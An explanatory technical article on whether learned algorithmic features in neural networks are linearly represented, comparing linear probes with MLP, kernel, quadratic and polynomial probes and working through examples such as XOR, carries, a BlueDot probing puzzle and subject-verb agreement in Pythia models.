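# Are Learned Algorithmic Features Linear? Linear Probes, Nonlinear Baselines and Their Limits

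## What is a linear feature, and what does a linear probe measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The vector of numbers at one layer for a given input is called an activation. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, relies heavily on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

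Much of the evidence comes from language features such as sentiment or grammatical gender. Arithmetic, sorting and counting have an advantage, because the researcher knows what a correct procedure computes on the way to the answer. To add 47 and 38 by the school method, for example, one first adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. The carried 1 appears in neither the question nor the answer, 85. Algorithmic features are quantities of this kind, which a known algorithm for the task would compute along the way. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the counter in a program's loop as an example of a variable that makes sense only to someone who understands the program around it. For addition, researchers can list such variables in advance. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) targets four in each column: the correct digit, the digit that the model predicts,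 the incoming carry and the raw sum.

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, or pieces of words and numbers) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the stream starts as an embedding of the token, and how each layer takes in information by multiplying the stream by a matrix, then adds its own output to the stream. A carry could therefore be present after layer 20 but missing after layer 5, or present at one token but missing at the next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) accordingly fits a separate probe for each combination of trained model version, target quantity, column, type of token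 location and layer, with 32 layers in all.

### The probe and its score

A linear probe is a small regression that researchers train on frozen activations to predict a chosen quantity. Write h for the activation, a vector of d numbers. A linear regression probe predicts

ŷ = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and training picks the weights w and the constant b that make the squared errors smallest. Most versions add a penalty λ on large weights (ridge regression), which leaves a problem with an exact solution. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of word forms, uses W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X stacks the training activations in rows and Y stacks their labels.

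For a yes-or-no quantity such as a carry, a logistic probe puts the same weighted sum through a squashing function:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here p is the probability the probe assigns to "carry". It equals one half exactly where w·h + b = 0, so the boundary between "carry" and "no carry" is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. To predict a digit from 0 to 9, the probe computes ten such sums, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the largest sum.

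Linear probes are deliberately weak. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, report the usual argument that a flexible probe with enough training data can memorise the task by itself, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network. Even a linear probe can memorise a small training set. If each activation has d numbers, the probe can fit any labels on d + 1 examples in general position. Researchers therefore score the probe on examples held out from training. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), a study of sums between 200 and 999, used 4,500 problems for training and 500 for testing.

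For numerical targets the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the regression explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of y. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0. On held-out data a bad probe can fall below 0.

Accuracy can mislead when one answer to a yes-or-no question is much more common than the other. For example, a probe might predict whether a carry from the units column passes through the tens column because the tens digits add up to exactly 9. If all digits from 0 to 9 are equally likely, this happens in 4.5% of problems (0.45 × 0.10), so a probe that always answers "no" is right 95.5% of the time. AUC avoids this problem because it measures the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. A probe that always answers "no" gets an AUC of 0.5,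 the same as guessing. Balancing the data also helps. The carry experiments in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) use equal numbers of carry and no-carry problems, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Probe accuracy there starts to climb around layer 14 and comes close to 100% by layer 19.

Whether a feature counts as linear can depend on how the probe is scored. For example, if a layer stores only the sum s of the two units digits, from 0 to 18, along a single direction, a logistic probe with its threshold at 9.5 detects the carry without error and has an AUC of 1. A linear regression on the same activations, with the carry coded as 0 or 1, reaches an R² of only two thirds because a straight line cannot fit a step function.

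### What "linear" can mean

In that imagined layer, a probe recovers the carry perfectly, although the layer stores only the sum. Whether a value can be read from an activation is a separate question from how the network wrote it there. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formally distinguishes the two.

Their term for the reading side is linear accessibility: for each feature there is a probe vector b whose dot product with the activation comes within a small error of the feature's value. This is the claim that a successful linear probe supports. The claim about writing concerns the make-up of the activation itself. It holds that the activation is a sum

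h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

in which every feature has its own vector a and its value z sets how much of that vector goes in. A carry of 0 would contribute nothing, and a column sum of 14 would contribute twice as much as a column sum of 7. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls this property scalability: the length of the activation along the feature's direction measures the feature's strength.

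Features that are stored linearly cannot always be read accurately by a linear probe. For example, three feature vectors of equal length in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, add up to zero, so any linear probe's responses to them also add up to zero. A probe that responds with 1 to the first feature must therefore respond with −½, on average, to the other two, where the correct response is 0. If only one feature is active at a time, a nonlinear step that sets negative responses to zero corrects these errors. More generally, Garg and colleagues find that for m features, of which at most k are active at once, a layer needs on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons if the decoder may be nonlinear, while the number needed for linear decoding grows roughly with k². They prove that much the same bound as for linear decoding applies when the probe only has to classify features as present or absent,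 so applying a threshold to the probe's output does not remove the need for more neurons.

Their framework also implies that a probe's weights can differ from the direction in which the network writes a feature. If the network writes feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (1, 1), the probe that isolates feature 1 is (1, −1), because its dot product with feature 2's direction must be zero.

Researchers also disagree about what linear storage requires. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the hypothesis, defined a linear representation as one in which features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition combined two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares about the mathematical property,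 under which features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. A feature that occupies a plane can have this property. Olah left open whether to also require that a linear function can approximately read the feature's value. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on the correct formulation and gives an example that is hard to reconcile with the scaling condition. If a network stores a cosine, doubling it gives a different cosine or an impossible one, not a stronger version of the same one.

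A further claim is that the network's own later layers use the value through a linear step. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture requires this. Attention moves information between tokens through linear maps, and the final step from the residual stream to the output scores is also linear. They prove that any feature passing through such a map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The nonlinear output step reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those training runs where the network happened to arrange its number embeddings in a circle.

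The experiment is more informative than the theorem, which covers only features that a linear map can decode. Whether a carry is such a feature is much of what one would want to know. The feed-forward layers of a transformer also begin with a linear step, but a nonlinear step follows, and a network could use the two together to extract a value that no single direction holds. Elhage and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it is inefficient. A probe also does not show which values the later layers use. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that a representation forms as logically distinct from the claim that the network uses it, and only an intervention on the activation can test the second claim.

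### Some features, or all of them?

Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, though he later thought he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the essay's title. Braun judges the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

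The main arguments against the hypothesis are counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list recurrent networks that encode a token's position by the size of a vector, in layers like an onion, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle. How much a circle counts against the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. A circle refutes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but it may still pass Olah's test of mathematical linearity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that ordered circles can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional.

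The weak form has the opposite trouble. No counterexample can touch it, because its defender can always reply that the feature in question was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that the general question has no definite answer and that a testable claim must fix four things: the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. Their definition says that a feature y is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a constant b for which

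E[ loss(W·h + b, y) ] ≤ ε

where the average runs over the stated data, and the loss and the tolerance ε belong to the definition of the feature. The imagined layer that stores the sum of the units digits shows why the loss has to be there. Its carry is linear if the loss counts misclassifications, and fails if the loss is squared error with a strict tolerance.

A claim that a feature is linear should also specify the layer and the data. According to the survey, the proofs that training favours linear structure apply to a model's last layer, but experiments have mostly found the clearest linear features in the middle layers, so the proofs cannot justify using a linear probe there. Scores also depend on the test data. Vector arithmetic on one set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. A claim about a carry should therefore name the model,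 the layer and token position, the column, the range of operands and the score.

### The XOR example

Binary addition is the smallest case in which all this matters. Adding two bits, a and b, gives a carry and a result bit. The carry is 1 only when both bits are 1. The result bit is a XOR b ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Suppose that an activation consists of the two bits and nothing else. The carry is easy: a + b exceeds 1.5 only for the pair (1, 1). For the XOR, a linear classifier would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c that satisfy four conditions:

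| a | b | a XOR b | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c is at most 0, w₁ + w₂ + c is also positive, which contradicts the last row, so no line separates the two classes. The best linear classifier gets three of the four cases right. When all four pairs are equally common, a linear regression has an R² of 0 because XOR is uncorrelated with either bit.

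Now let an earlier layer compute the product ab and add it to the activation as another coordinate. The sum of two bits equals the result bit plus twice the carry, and the carry is ab, so

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

A linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 now recovers the XOR exactly. Only the representation has changed, so whether XOR is linear depends on the representation. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about networks in general, arguing that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input and that linearity concerns only the map from features to activations.

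The data can also change the answer. If the pair (1, 1) is left out, XOR equals a + b, which is linear in the bits alone. If every example has b = 0, XOR is identical to a, so training on those examples cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. The toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests why such a probe may still learn the simpler feature. Both a bit and its XOR with another bit are linearly readable in that network, but the XOR needs larger weights (by the published coefficients, the sum of their squares is nearly six times as large), so the usual penalty on large weights favours the plain bit.

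### When a linear probe fails

A held-out score near chance has at least four possible explanations. The simplest is that the quantity is absent from the activations being probed. A network can add without computing a carry, for instance by memorising the sums of pairs of numbers, and a network that does compute one may represent it at another layer or token.

A linear probe can also fail because the activation contains the quantity in a form that no flat boundary can separate. In the division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, the linear probe scored 20%, but the nonlinear output step scored 95% from the same hidden states, so the quantity must have been present.

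The label can also differ from what the network computed, because researchers usually compute labels from correct arithmetic. If a model's digit comes out one too low, *The Shape of Addition* infers that the model's internal carry was one too low, assuming that the model adds the digits within each column correctly. A probe that recovered this internal carry would be marked wrong if its label were the true carry. Such mismatches can be systematic, as researchers found with a network trained on the board game Othello.

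Finally, the probe may have had too few examples. At a width of 4,096 numbers, a ten-way digit probe has about 41,000 weights to fit, and 4,500 problems are too few to determine them without a regularization penalty. The symptoms are a high score on the training examples but a low one on the held-out examples, and a held-out score that keeps rising as the researcher adds data. The problem is worst for rare cases. Among 4,500 four-digit additions with random digits, only about two have a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all three remaining columns, each of which adds up to 9. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* includes a separate group of problems made up of long carry chains, along with a group of decoys that look likely to carry but contain no long chain.

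## How is a linear probe compared with a nonlinear one?

When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe helps show whether the quantity is missing or only stored nonlinearly. Researchers train both probes on the same activations and labels, then compute the probe gap, which is the nonlinear probe's score minus the linear probe's. If both scores are high and the gap is near zero, a linear probe is enough to read the quantity. A large gap means a nonlinear function of the activations predicts the quantity much better than a linear one.

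### How to run the comparison

1. Choose a quantity, a layer and a token position, and save the activations for a large set of inputs.
2. Split the inputs into training, validation and test sets. *Model Internal Sleuthing* uses 70%, 10% and 20%.
3. Train the linear probe with several penalties on large weights, and keep the version with the best validation score.
4. Tune the nonlinear probe on the same validation set, varying its size as well as its penalty, and stop training when the validation score stops improving.
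5. Score both probes on the test set with the same measure.
6. Repeat with other random seeds and report the gap with its uncertainty.

Tuning only one of the probes can create or hide a gap between them, for example if the linear probe overfits because its penalty is too weak. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) adds a second linear probe at the same layer, a difference-of-means probe, to guard against this. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and its threshold is halfway between those averages. It has no penalty to tune, so comparing it with the logistic probe shows whether the penalty helps or hurts.

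The uncertainty in the accuracy gap should come from comparing the two probes on each test example. Suppose the linear probe gets 90% of 500 test problems right and the nonlinear probe gets 92%. If only the nonlinear probe is right on 20 problems and only the linear probe is right on 10, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.8. Even with the smaller figure, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the true gap might be zero.

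Random seeds add a second source of variation, especially for neural-network probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes over four seeds on networks trained for algorithmic tasks, including Dyck, which requires tracking open brackets. At the layers where the task's state becomes readable, the largest gap was 0.75 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. In the first layer of a Mamba network (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), the gap on Dyck averaged 6.05 points, with a standard deviation of 2.11. *Refit the Probe* attributes this larger gap to partly nonlinear encodings in early layers, which deeper layers turn into linear ones. With only four seeds, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from roughly 2.7 to 9.4 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

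The gap can also be negative. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, it lies between −0.2 and −0.5 across several languages when the probes predict a word's dictionary form. A likely reason is the size of the MLP. There are thousands of dictionary forms, and the MLP has to pass everything through 64 hidden units, while the linear probe can use all of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in the activation. (Elsewhere the paper reports that MLPs do better than linear regression on this task, which is hard to reconcile with the negative gaps.)

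*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of how the image-and-text model CLIP represents spatial relations, found that an MLP did not recover the relations that a linear probe missed in CLIP's last layer. The MLP raised the paper's score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086, while logistic regression, a linear probe, reached 0.359 on sparse word-count vectors alone.

One way to avoid such failures is to give the nonlinear probe a linear part, f(h) = w·h + b + g(h), and start training with w and b taken from the fitted linear probe and g at zero. The nonlinear probe then starts with the linear probe's score, and if it scores lower than the linear probe on the test set after training, that is a sign of overfitting.

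*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the term "probe gap" differently. It also subtracts linear accuracy from MLP accuracy, but it gets the linear accuracy by applying the model's own output projection directly to the layer, not by training a linear probe. The paper treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but the gap can also be large when a concept is encoded linearly, along a single direction that the output projection ignores.

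### Which shapes each probe can detect

The most common nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer:

f(h) = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each hidden unit is zero on one side of a hyperplane and increases linearly on the other. Adding up many units gives a surface of flat pieces joined at folds. Two units are enough to compute the XOR of two bits, because a XOR b = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). With enough hidden units, an MLP can approximate any continuous function. This makes it a good first test for nonlinear structure, but we learn little from its success about what that structure is.

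A quadratic probe is easier to interpret. It adds the products of all pairs of activation coordinates to the linear probe:

f(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + b

The matrix A holds one weight for each pair of activation coordinates. The quadratic probe's boundary, where f equals zero, can be an ellipsoid, a pair of parallel planes or a saddle-shaped surface. The probe can therefore detect XOR, distance from a centre, or the size of a projection regardless of its sign.

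Higher-degree polynomials can fit boundaries with more bends, but a term of degree k needs on the order of dᵏ weights for an activation with d coordinates. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, cut this cost by building each term from R directions u₁ to u_R:

λ₁(u₁·h)ᵏ + … + λ_R(u_R·h)ᵏ

A researcher fits the linear probe first and freezes it, then fits and freezes the quadratic term, and so on. Because each probe contains the previous one, the researcher can see how much each degree adds. The method was designed to detect harmful requests to language models. On some models, it improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for particular categories of request. Overall, it matched or beat MLPs with the same number of parameters.

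Kernel probes compare a new activation with the training examples. With the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, the score is

f(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

so each training example hᵢ has a say that fades with distance, and σ sets how quickly. Such a probe can detect separate islands of positive examples. It has trouble when the relevant structure occupies a few directions among thousands, because the distance counts every direction equally.

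For cyclic quantities, a circular probe fits two linear regressions, one to cos(2πy/T) and one to sin(2πy/T), where T is the length of the cycle. The two predictions are the coordinates of a point whose angle gives an estimate of y. With T = 10, the digits 9 and 0 are neighbours, which researchers have found useful when probing language models for digits. Only the final conversion to an angle is nonlinear, so success shows that the values lie in a ring on a plane in activation space.

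*Model Internal Sleuthing* also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees. They reached accuracies of 0.65 to 0.90 on grammatical endings, such as those marking tense and number, while linear probes and MLPs mostly reached 0.9 to 1.0. Each branch of a standard decision tree tests a single neuron, so a forest needs many branches to approximate a direction that spans hundreds of neurons, and its lower accuracy is not evidence against a linear encoding.

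### Kernel probes for sentence structure

A nonlinear probe usually has more parameters than a linear one, which makes a fair comparison difficult. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, removed this difference. They started from a probe by Hewitt and Manning that estimates how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. It learns a matrix B and uses the distance

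d = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

between the transformed activations of the two words. White and colleagues kept B and replaced the distance with one that an RBF kernel defines:

d² = 2 − 2·exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

White and colleagues tested the probes on the language model BERT in six languages. The RBF probe recovered more of the syntax tree's links than the linear probe in every language, and all six improvements were significant in paired permutation tests. The share of links recovered rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. A polynomial kernel helped only in those two languages, and a sigmoid kernel made the results worse in all six. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes part of its syntactic information nonlinearly, and pointed out that the RBF formula resembles the exponential in BERT's attention mechanism. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with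 Non-Linearity, and More*, redesigned the nonlinear probes and also found RBF more effective than a linear probe on BERT.

The formula gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. For a given B, the RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance rises, so both rank the word pairs in the same order. The algorithm that builds the tree uses only this order, so a linear probe with the same B could recover any tree that the RBF probe recovers.

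The improvement must come from training, which produces a different B. The RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, which determine the links of the tree. White and colleagues mention this as a partial explanation. On their other measure, which ranks all distances in a sentence, RBF beat the linear probe in only three of the six languages. The two probes have the same number of parameters, but they still differ in how they learn.

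### The BlueDot puzzle

In 2026 BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published a puzzle in which one feature shows an unusually clear probe gap. A pre-trained encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, from which a small network predicts eight yes-or-no features of the text, such as whether it is a question or mentions a food, a colour or a country. Solvers had to find the one feature that the network represents nonlinearly in the 64 activations after its second hidden layer.

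For seven of the features, the linear probe and the MLP both have an AUC of at least 0.994, and their AUCs never differ by more than 0.001. For "country", the linear probe has an AUC of 0.487, about the same as guessing, while the MLP reaches 0.987. The activations must contain the information, because the rest of the network uses them to predict country with about 96% accuracy. Researchers rarely know in advance that the information is present when they look for an intermediate quantity in a larger model.

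To find the shape, one can test whether country is a logical combination of two other features. The other seven features form 21 pairs, and trying XOR, AND and OR on each pair gives 63 tests. The best combination matches the country label in only 51.2% of cases. This check could miss a combination of three features, but there is little reason to expect one because the labels describe largely unrelated properties of the text.

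Another possibility is that the country sentences form a cluster. Assigning each sentence to the class with the nearer average activation gives an accuracy of 49.5%. This might seem to rule out a cluster with a single centre, but it does not. If m₁ and m₀ are the two class averages, the rule ‖h − m₁‖² < ‖h − m₀‖² simplifies to

2(m₁ − m₀)·h > ‖m₁‖² − ‖m₀‖²

which is a linear boundary. The test is the difference-of-means probe again. It would also fail on a tight ball of country sentences inside a shell of other sentences, because the two groups would have the same average.

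The length of the activation vector is more informative. Using it as the score for country gives an AUC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the order reversed. Country sentences tend to have shorter vectors, but length alone leaves much unexplained, which suggests that distance from the centre matters more in some directions than in others.

A quadratic probe can weight the directions differently. Reducing the 64 activations to their first eight principal components, the directions in which they vary most, keeps the probe small. A logistic regression on these eight values, their squares and their products reaches an AUC of 0.973. The AUC is 0.86 with two components and 0.99 with about twelve.

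The eigenvalues of the probe's matrix A then show the shape. Any symmetric matrix has perpendicular axes q₁, q₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, such that

hᵀAh = λ₁(q₁·h)² + λ₂(q₂·h)² + …

In this case, one eigenvalue is positive and seven are negative. The largest in magnitude is −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. Because it is negative, the score for country falls as the activation moves away from zero in either direction along its eigenvector. This axis alone predicts country with an AUC of 0.944.

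This axis is close to one that the network already uses. Its cosine similarity with the linear probe's direction for food is 0.87, and no other feature's direction exceeds 0.4. The squared projection on the food direction predicts country with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than the quadratic probe with eight components. The food probe was trained without country labels, so this result cannot come from a flexible probe fitting those labels.

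The sign of the projection thus indicates food, and its size indicates country, with small values meaning yes. The two labels are almost independent: the four combinations occur 368, 386, 381 and 365 times. Along the axis, the sentences fall into four groups of nearly equal size:

| Position on the food axis | Food | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Far negative | no | no |
| Near zero, negative | no | yes |
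| Near zero, positive | yes | yes |
| Far positive | yes | no |

Ranking sentences by their position puts half of the non-country sentences below the country sentences and half above, so the AUC is near 0.5. A threshold between the first two groups would still classify three of the four groups correctly. Logistic regression does not find this threshold because position and country are uncorrelated, so a weight close to zero minimises its loss.

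A probe that first compresses the 64 activations to one learned direction predicts country with 94.7% accuracy. With two directions it reaches 97.3%, as good as using all 64. In the plane formed by these two directions, country sentences lie near the centre and the others lie farther out. A sentence's direction from the centre predicts food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy each, but does not predict country.

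The answer also depends on where one probes. Just before the second layer's ReLU, a linear probe can read country well. Most of the signal sits in 53 neurons that are negative for nearly every sentence, and a linear probe on these alone has an accuracy of 98.1%. The ReLU sets them to zero, which deletes the linear copy and leaves the copy based on distance. Such a neat deletion suggests that BlueDot trained the network to hide the feature at this point. If so, the puzzle shows how to identify a nonlinear feature, but not how common such features are in ordinary networks.

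### The polynomial hierarchy

There are infinitely many kinds of nonlinear probe, and the choice among them can look arbitrary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes choosing by the principle that a claim about what a hidden layer represents should not depend on the layer's coordinates, because they are partly a matter of convention.

A network computes its output scores as Λh, where h is the vector of last-layer activations and Λ is a matrix. For any invertible matrix G, replacing every h with Gh and Λ with ΛG⁻¹ leaves all the scores the same. Lee and Kondor prove the converse: if two models give the same scores on every input, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof assumes that the activations span the whole space and that the output matrices have full rank. If the output step also adds constant terms, the activations may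 differ by an affine map, which is a linear map followed by a shift.

The principle requires that if a probe family contains f(h), it also contains f(Ah + b) for every invertible A and every b. To keep the probes simple, Lee and Kondor also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only continuous families that satisfy both conditions, apart from the family containing only the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives quadratic probes.

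The reasoning is easiest to follow for a probe with a single input x.

- **Shifts.** If f(x) belongs to the family, so does f(x + a), and so does the difference between them divided by a. As a shrinks to zero, this becomes the derivative, which must therefore belong to the family too.
- **Finite dimension.** The derivatives f, f′, f″ and so on cannot all be independent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. The only functions with this property are polynomials, exponentials, sine waves, and their products and sums.
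- **Stretches.** If sin(x) belongs to the family, then so do sin(2x), sin(3x) and all the others. These are all independent, so the family would have infinitely many dimensions. Exponentials fail for the same reason, which leaves only polynomials.
- **Completeness.** If the family contains x², it contains (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, and differences between such functions produce x and 1. The family therefore contains every polynomial up to its highest degree.

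With several inputs, rotations and other linear changes also generate all the products of the highest degree, such as x₁x₂ from x₁².

Raising the degree of a polynomial probe lets it detect patterns that it could not detect at the degree below. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 scored at chance, while those of degree N reached accuracies of 0.985 to 0.995. If a network placed the ten digits in order around a circle, a polynomial probe would need degree 5 to separate odd from even. So if a quadratic probe fails, the feature may still be stored nonlinearly.

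The theorem's symmetry holds for the final layer, where a linear step produces the output, but it may not hold in the middle of a network. The next step there may be nonlinear, and replacing h with Gh can then change the network's computation in ways that adjusting the later weights cannot undo. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have different or only approximate symmetries, which could permit other probes. Most searches for carries and other intermediate quantities take place in those layers.

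The second limit concerns MLPs. An MLP with a fixed number of hidden units satisfies the coordinate principle, because its first layer can absorb any affine map. The theorem excludes it only because such MLPs do not form a linear space, since the sum of two generally needs twice as many hidden units. The case against MLPs therefore depends on how they train. Lee and Kondor tested this on activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, retraining each probe after each of 20 random changes of coordinates. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.188 for the MLP, 0.004 for the full quadratic probe and 0.001 for the linear probe.

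### The low-rank quadratic probe

The computation needed to train a full quadratic probe grows quickly with the number of coordinates. With 512 coordinates, the probe has 131,841 parameters, and Lee and Kondor took 44 minutes to train one to recognise whether a word is singular or plural. It scored 0.917, while a linear probe scored 0.919 after 38 seconds of training. With 5,120 coordinates, the quadratic probe would have more than 13 million parameters.

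A low-rank version keeps only a few products of linear functions. With a single product, the rank-1 probe is

f(h) = α(u·h + a)(v·h + b) + w·h + c

An affine change of coordinates turns each bracket into another bracket of the same kind, so the rank stays the same. Limiting the number of coordinate pairs with non-zero weights does not work as well, because a change of coordinates can increase that number, for example by turning x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂².

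Lee and Kondor tested the idea on the area of a rectangle, embedding its width and height, each between 0 and 1, in 64 noisy coordinates. The rank-1 probe reached an R² of 0.984 with 196 parameters, and the full quadratic reached 1.000 with 2,145. The linear probe reached 0.853, even though the activations contained only the two sides and not their product. If the sides are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a linear function can explain at most 6/7 of the variance in area, or about 0.857. An R² of 0.85 can therefore look like strong evidence of a linear feature when the layer contains only that feature's factors.

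Lee and Kondor's main test on real language uses subject–verb agreement. If singular is −1 and plural is +1, a subject and a verb agree when the product of their values is 1. This is the XOR pattern with the labels reversed. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number and tense, applied them to the subject and to the verb, and combined the 60 scores with a linear, full quadratic or rank-1 quadratic classifier. The table gives the AUC for three sizes of Pythia model.

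| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Rank-1 gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic classifier can represent everything that the rank-1 version can, but it does worse on the test set. It has 1,830 quadratic features for 4,000 training pairs, and its AUC on the training data is at least 0.995, a clear sign of overfitting. The measured gap therefore depends heavily on which nonlinear probe is used. For Pythia-70M, it is 8.6 points with the full quadratic classifier and 16.8 with the rank-1 version.

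The gain does not show that Pythia stores agreement nonlinearly. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences so that the probes could not recognise individual sentences. Pythia had processed the two words separately and could not have compared them, so the quadratic classifier made the comparison.

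## How much can a probe recover when the network has not computed the feature?

A probe can do part of the task itself, as the quadratic classifier did in the agreement test. This can also happen when a network receives all its inputs together. Suppose a transformer reads two numbers, a and b, and a researcher probes a middle layer for the larger number. The layer might hold that number, or it might hold only a and b, in which case the probe does the comparison. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs to know what score a probe would get from the inputs alone.

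### What a linear probe scores on the inputs

Let a and b be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the layer hold their values and nothing else. A linear probe recovers a + b exactly, so its R² is 1. For the product, write

ab = (a + b)/2 − 1/4 + (a − ½)(b − ½)

The last term is uncorrelated with both a and b, so a linear probe misses all of it. The linear part has variance 1/24 and the last term has variance 1/144, which gives the earlier R² limit of 6/7 for the area of a rectangle.

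The maximum splits in a similar way:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The larger of two numbers a and b is their midpoint plus half the distance between them. If a and b are independent and uniform on [0, 1], replacing them with 1 − a and 1 − b leaves the distance unchanged but reverses the sign of its correlation with each number. Both correlations must therefore be zero, so a linear probe on a and b can recover only the midpoint. The midpoint has variance 1/24 and the half-distance has variance 1/72, which add up to 1/18, so the probe's R² is (1/24)/(1/18) = 3/4.

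The score falls as the list gets longer. If the maximum M of n uniform numbers equals m, the other n − 1 numbers are uniform between 0 and m, so the expected total is m + (n − 1)m/2 = (n + 1)m/2. The covariance of the total S with M is therefore (n + 1)/2 times the variance of M. By symmetry the best linear probe gives every number the same weight, and since Var(S) = n/12 and Var(M) = n/((n + 1)²(n + 2)),

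R² = Cov(S, M)² / (Var(S)·Var(M)) = 3/(n + 2)

For ten numbers this is only 0.25.

Transformers usually receive each number as a token with its own embedding vector, not as a plain value. This is closer to a one-hot code, where every possible value has its own coordinate. A linear probe on one-hot inputs can assign any score to each value of a and each value of b, so it can fit any function of the form f(a) + g(b). For the maximum, the best such function is a²/2 + b²/2 + 1/3, which raises R² from 0.75 to 0.8. For n numbers, R² becomes (n + 2)/(2n + 1), which never drops below one half.

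The one-hot code does not help a linear probe recover XOR or a modular sum, the remainder of a + b after division by p. If a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from the integers 0 to p − 1, fixing either number leaves every remainder equally likely, so no function of a alone or b alone is correlated with the remainder.

| Quantity | R² from plain values | R² from one-hot inputs |
|---|---|---|
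| Sum of two numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Product of two numbers | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| Maximum of two numbers | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Maximum of ten numbers | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| XOR of two fair bits | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform modular sum | 0 | 0 |

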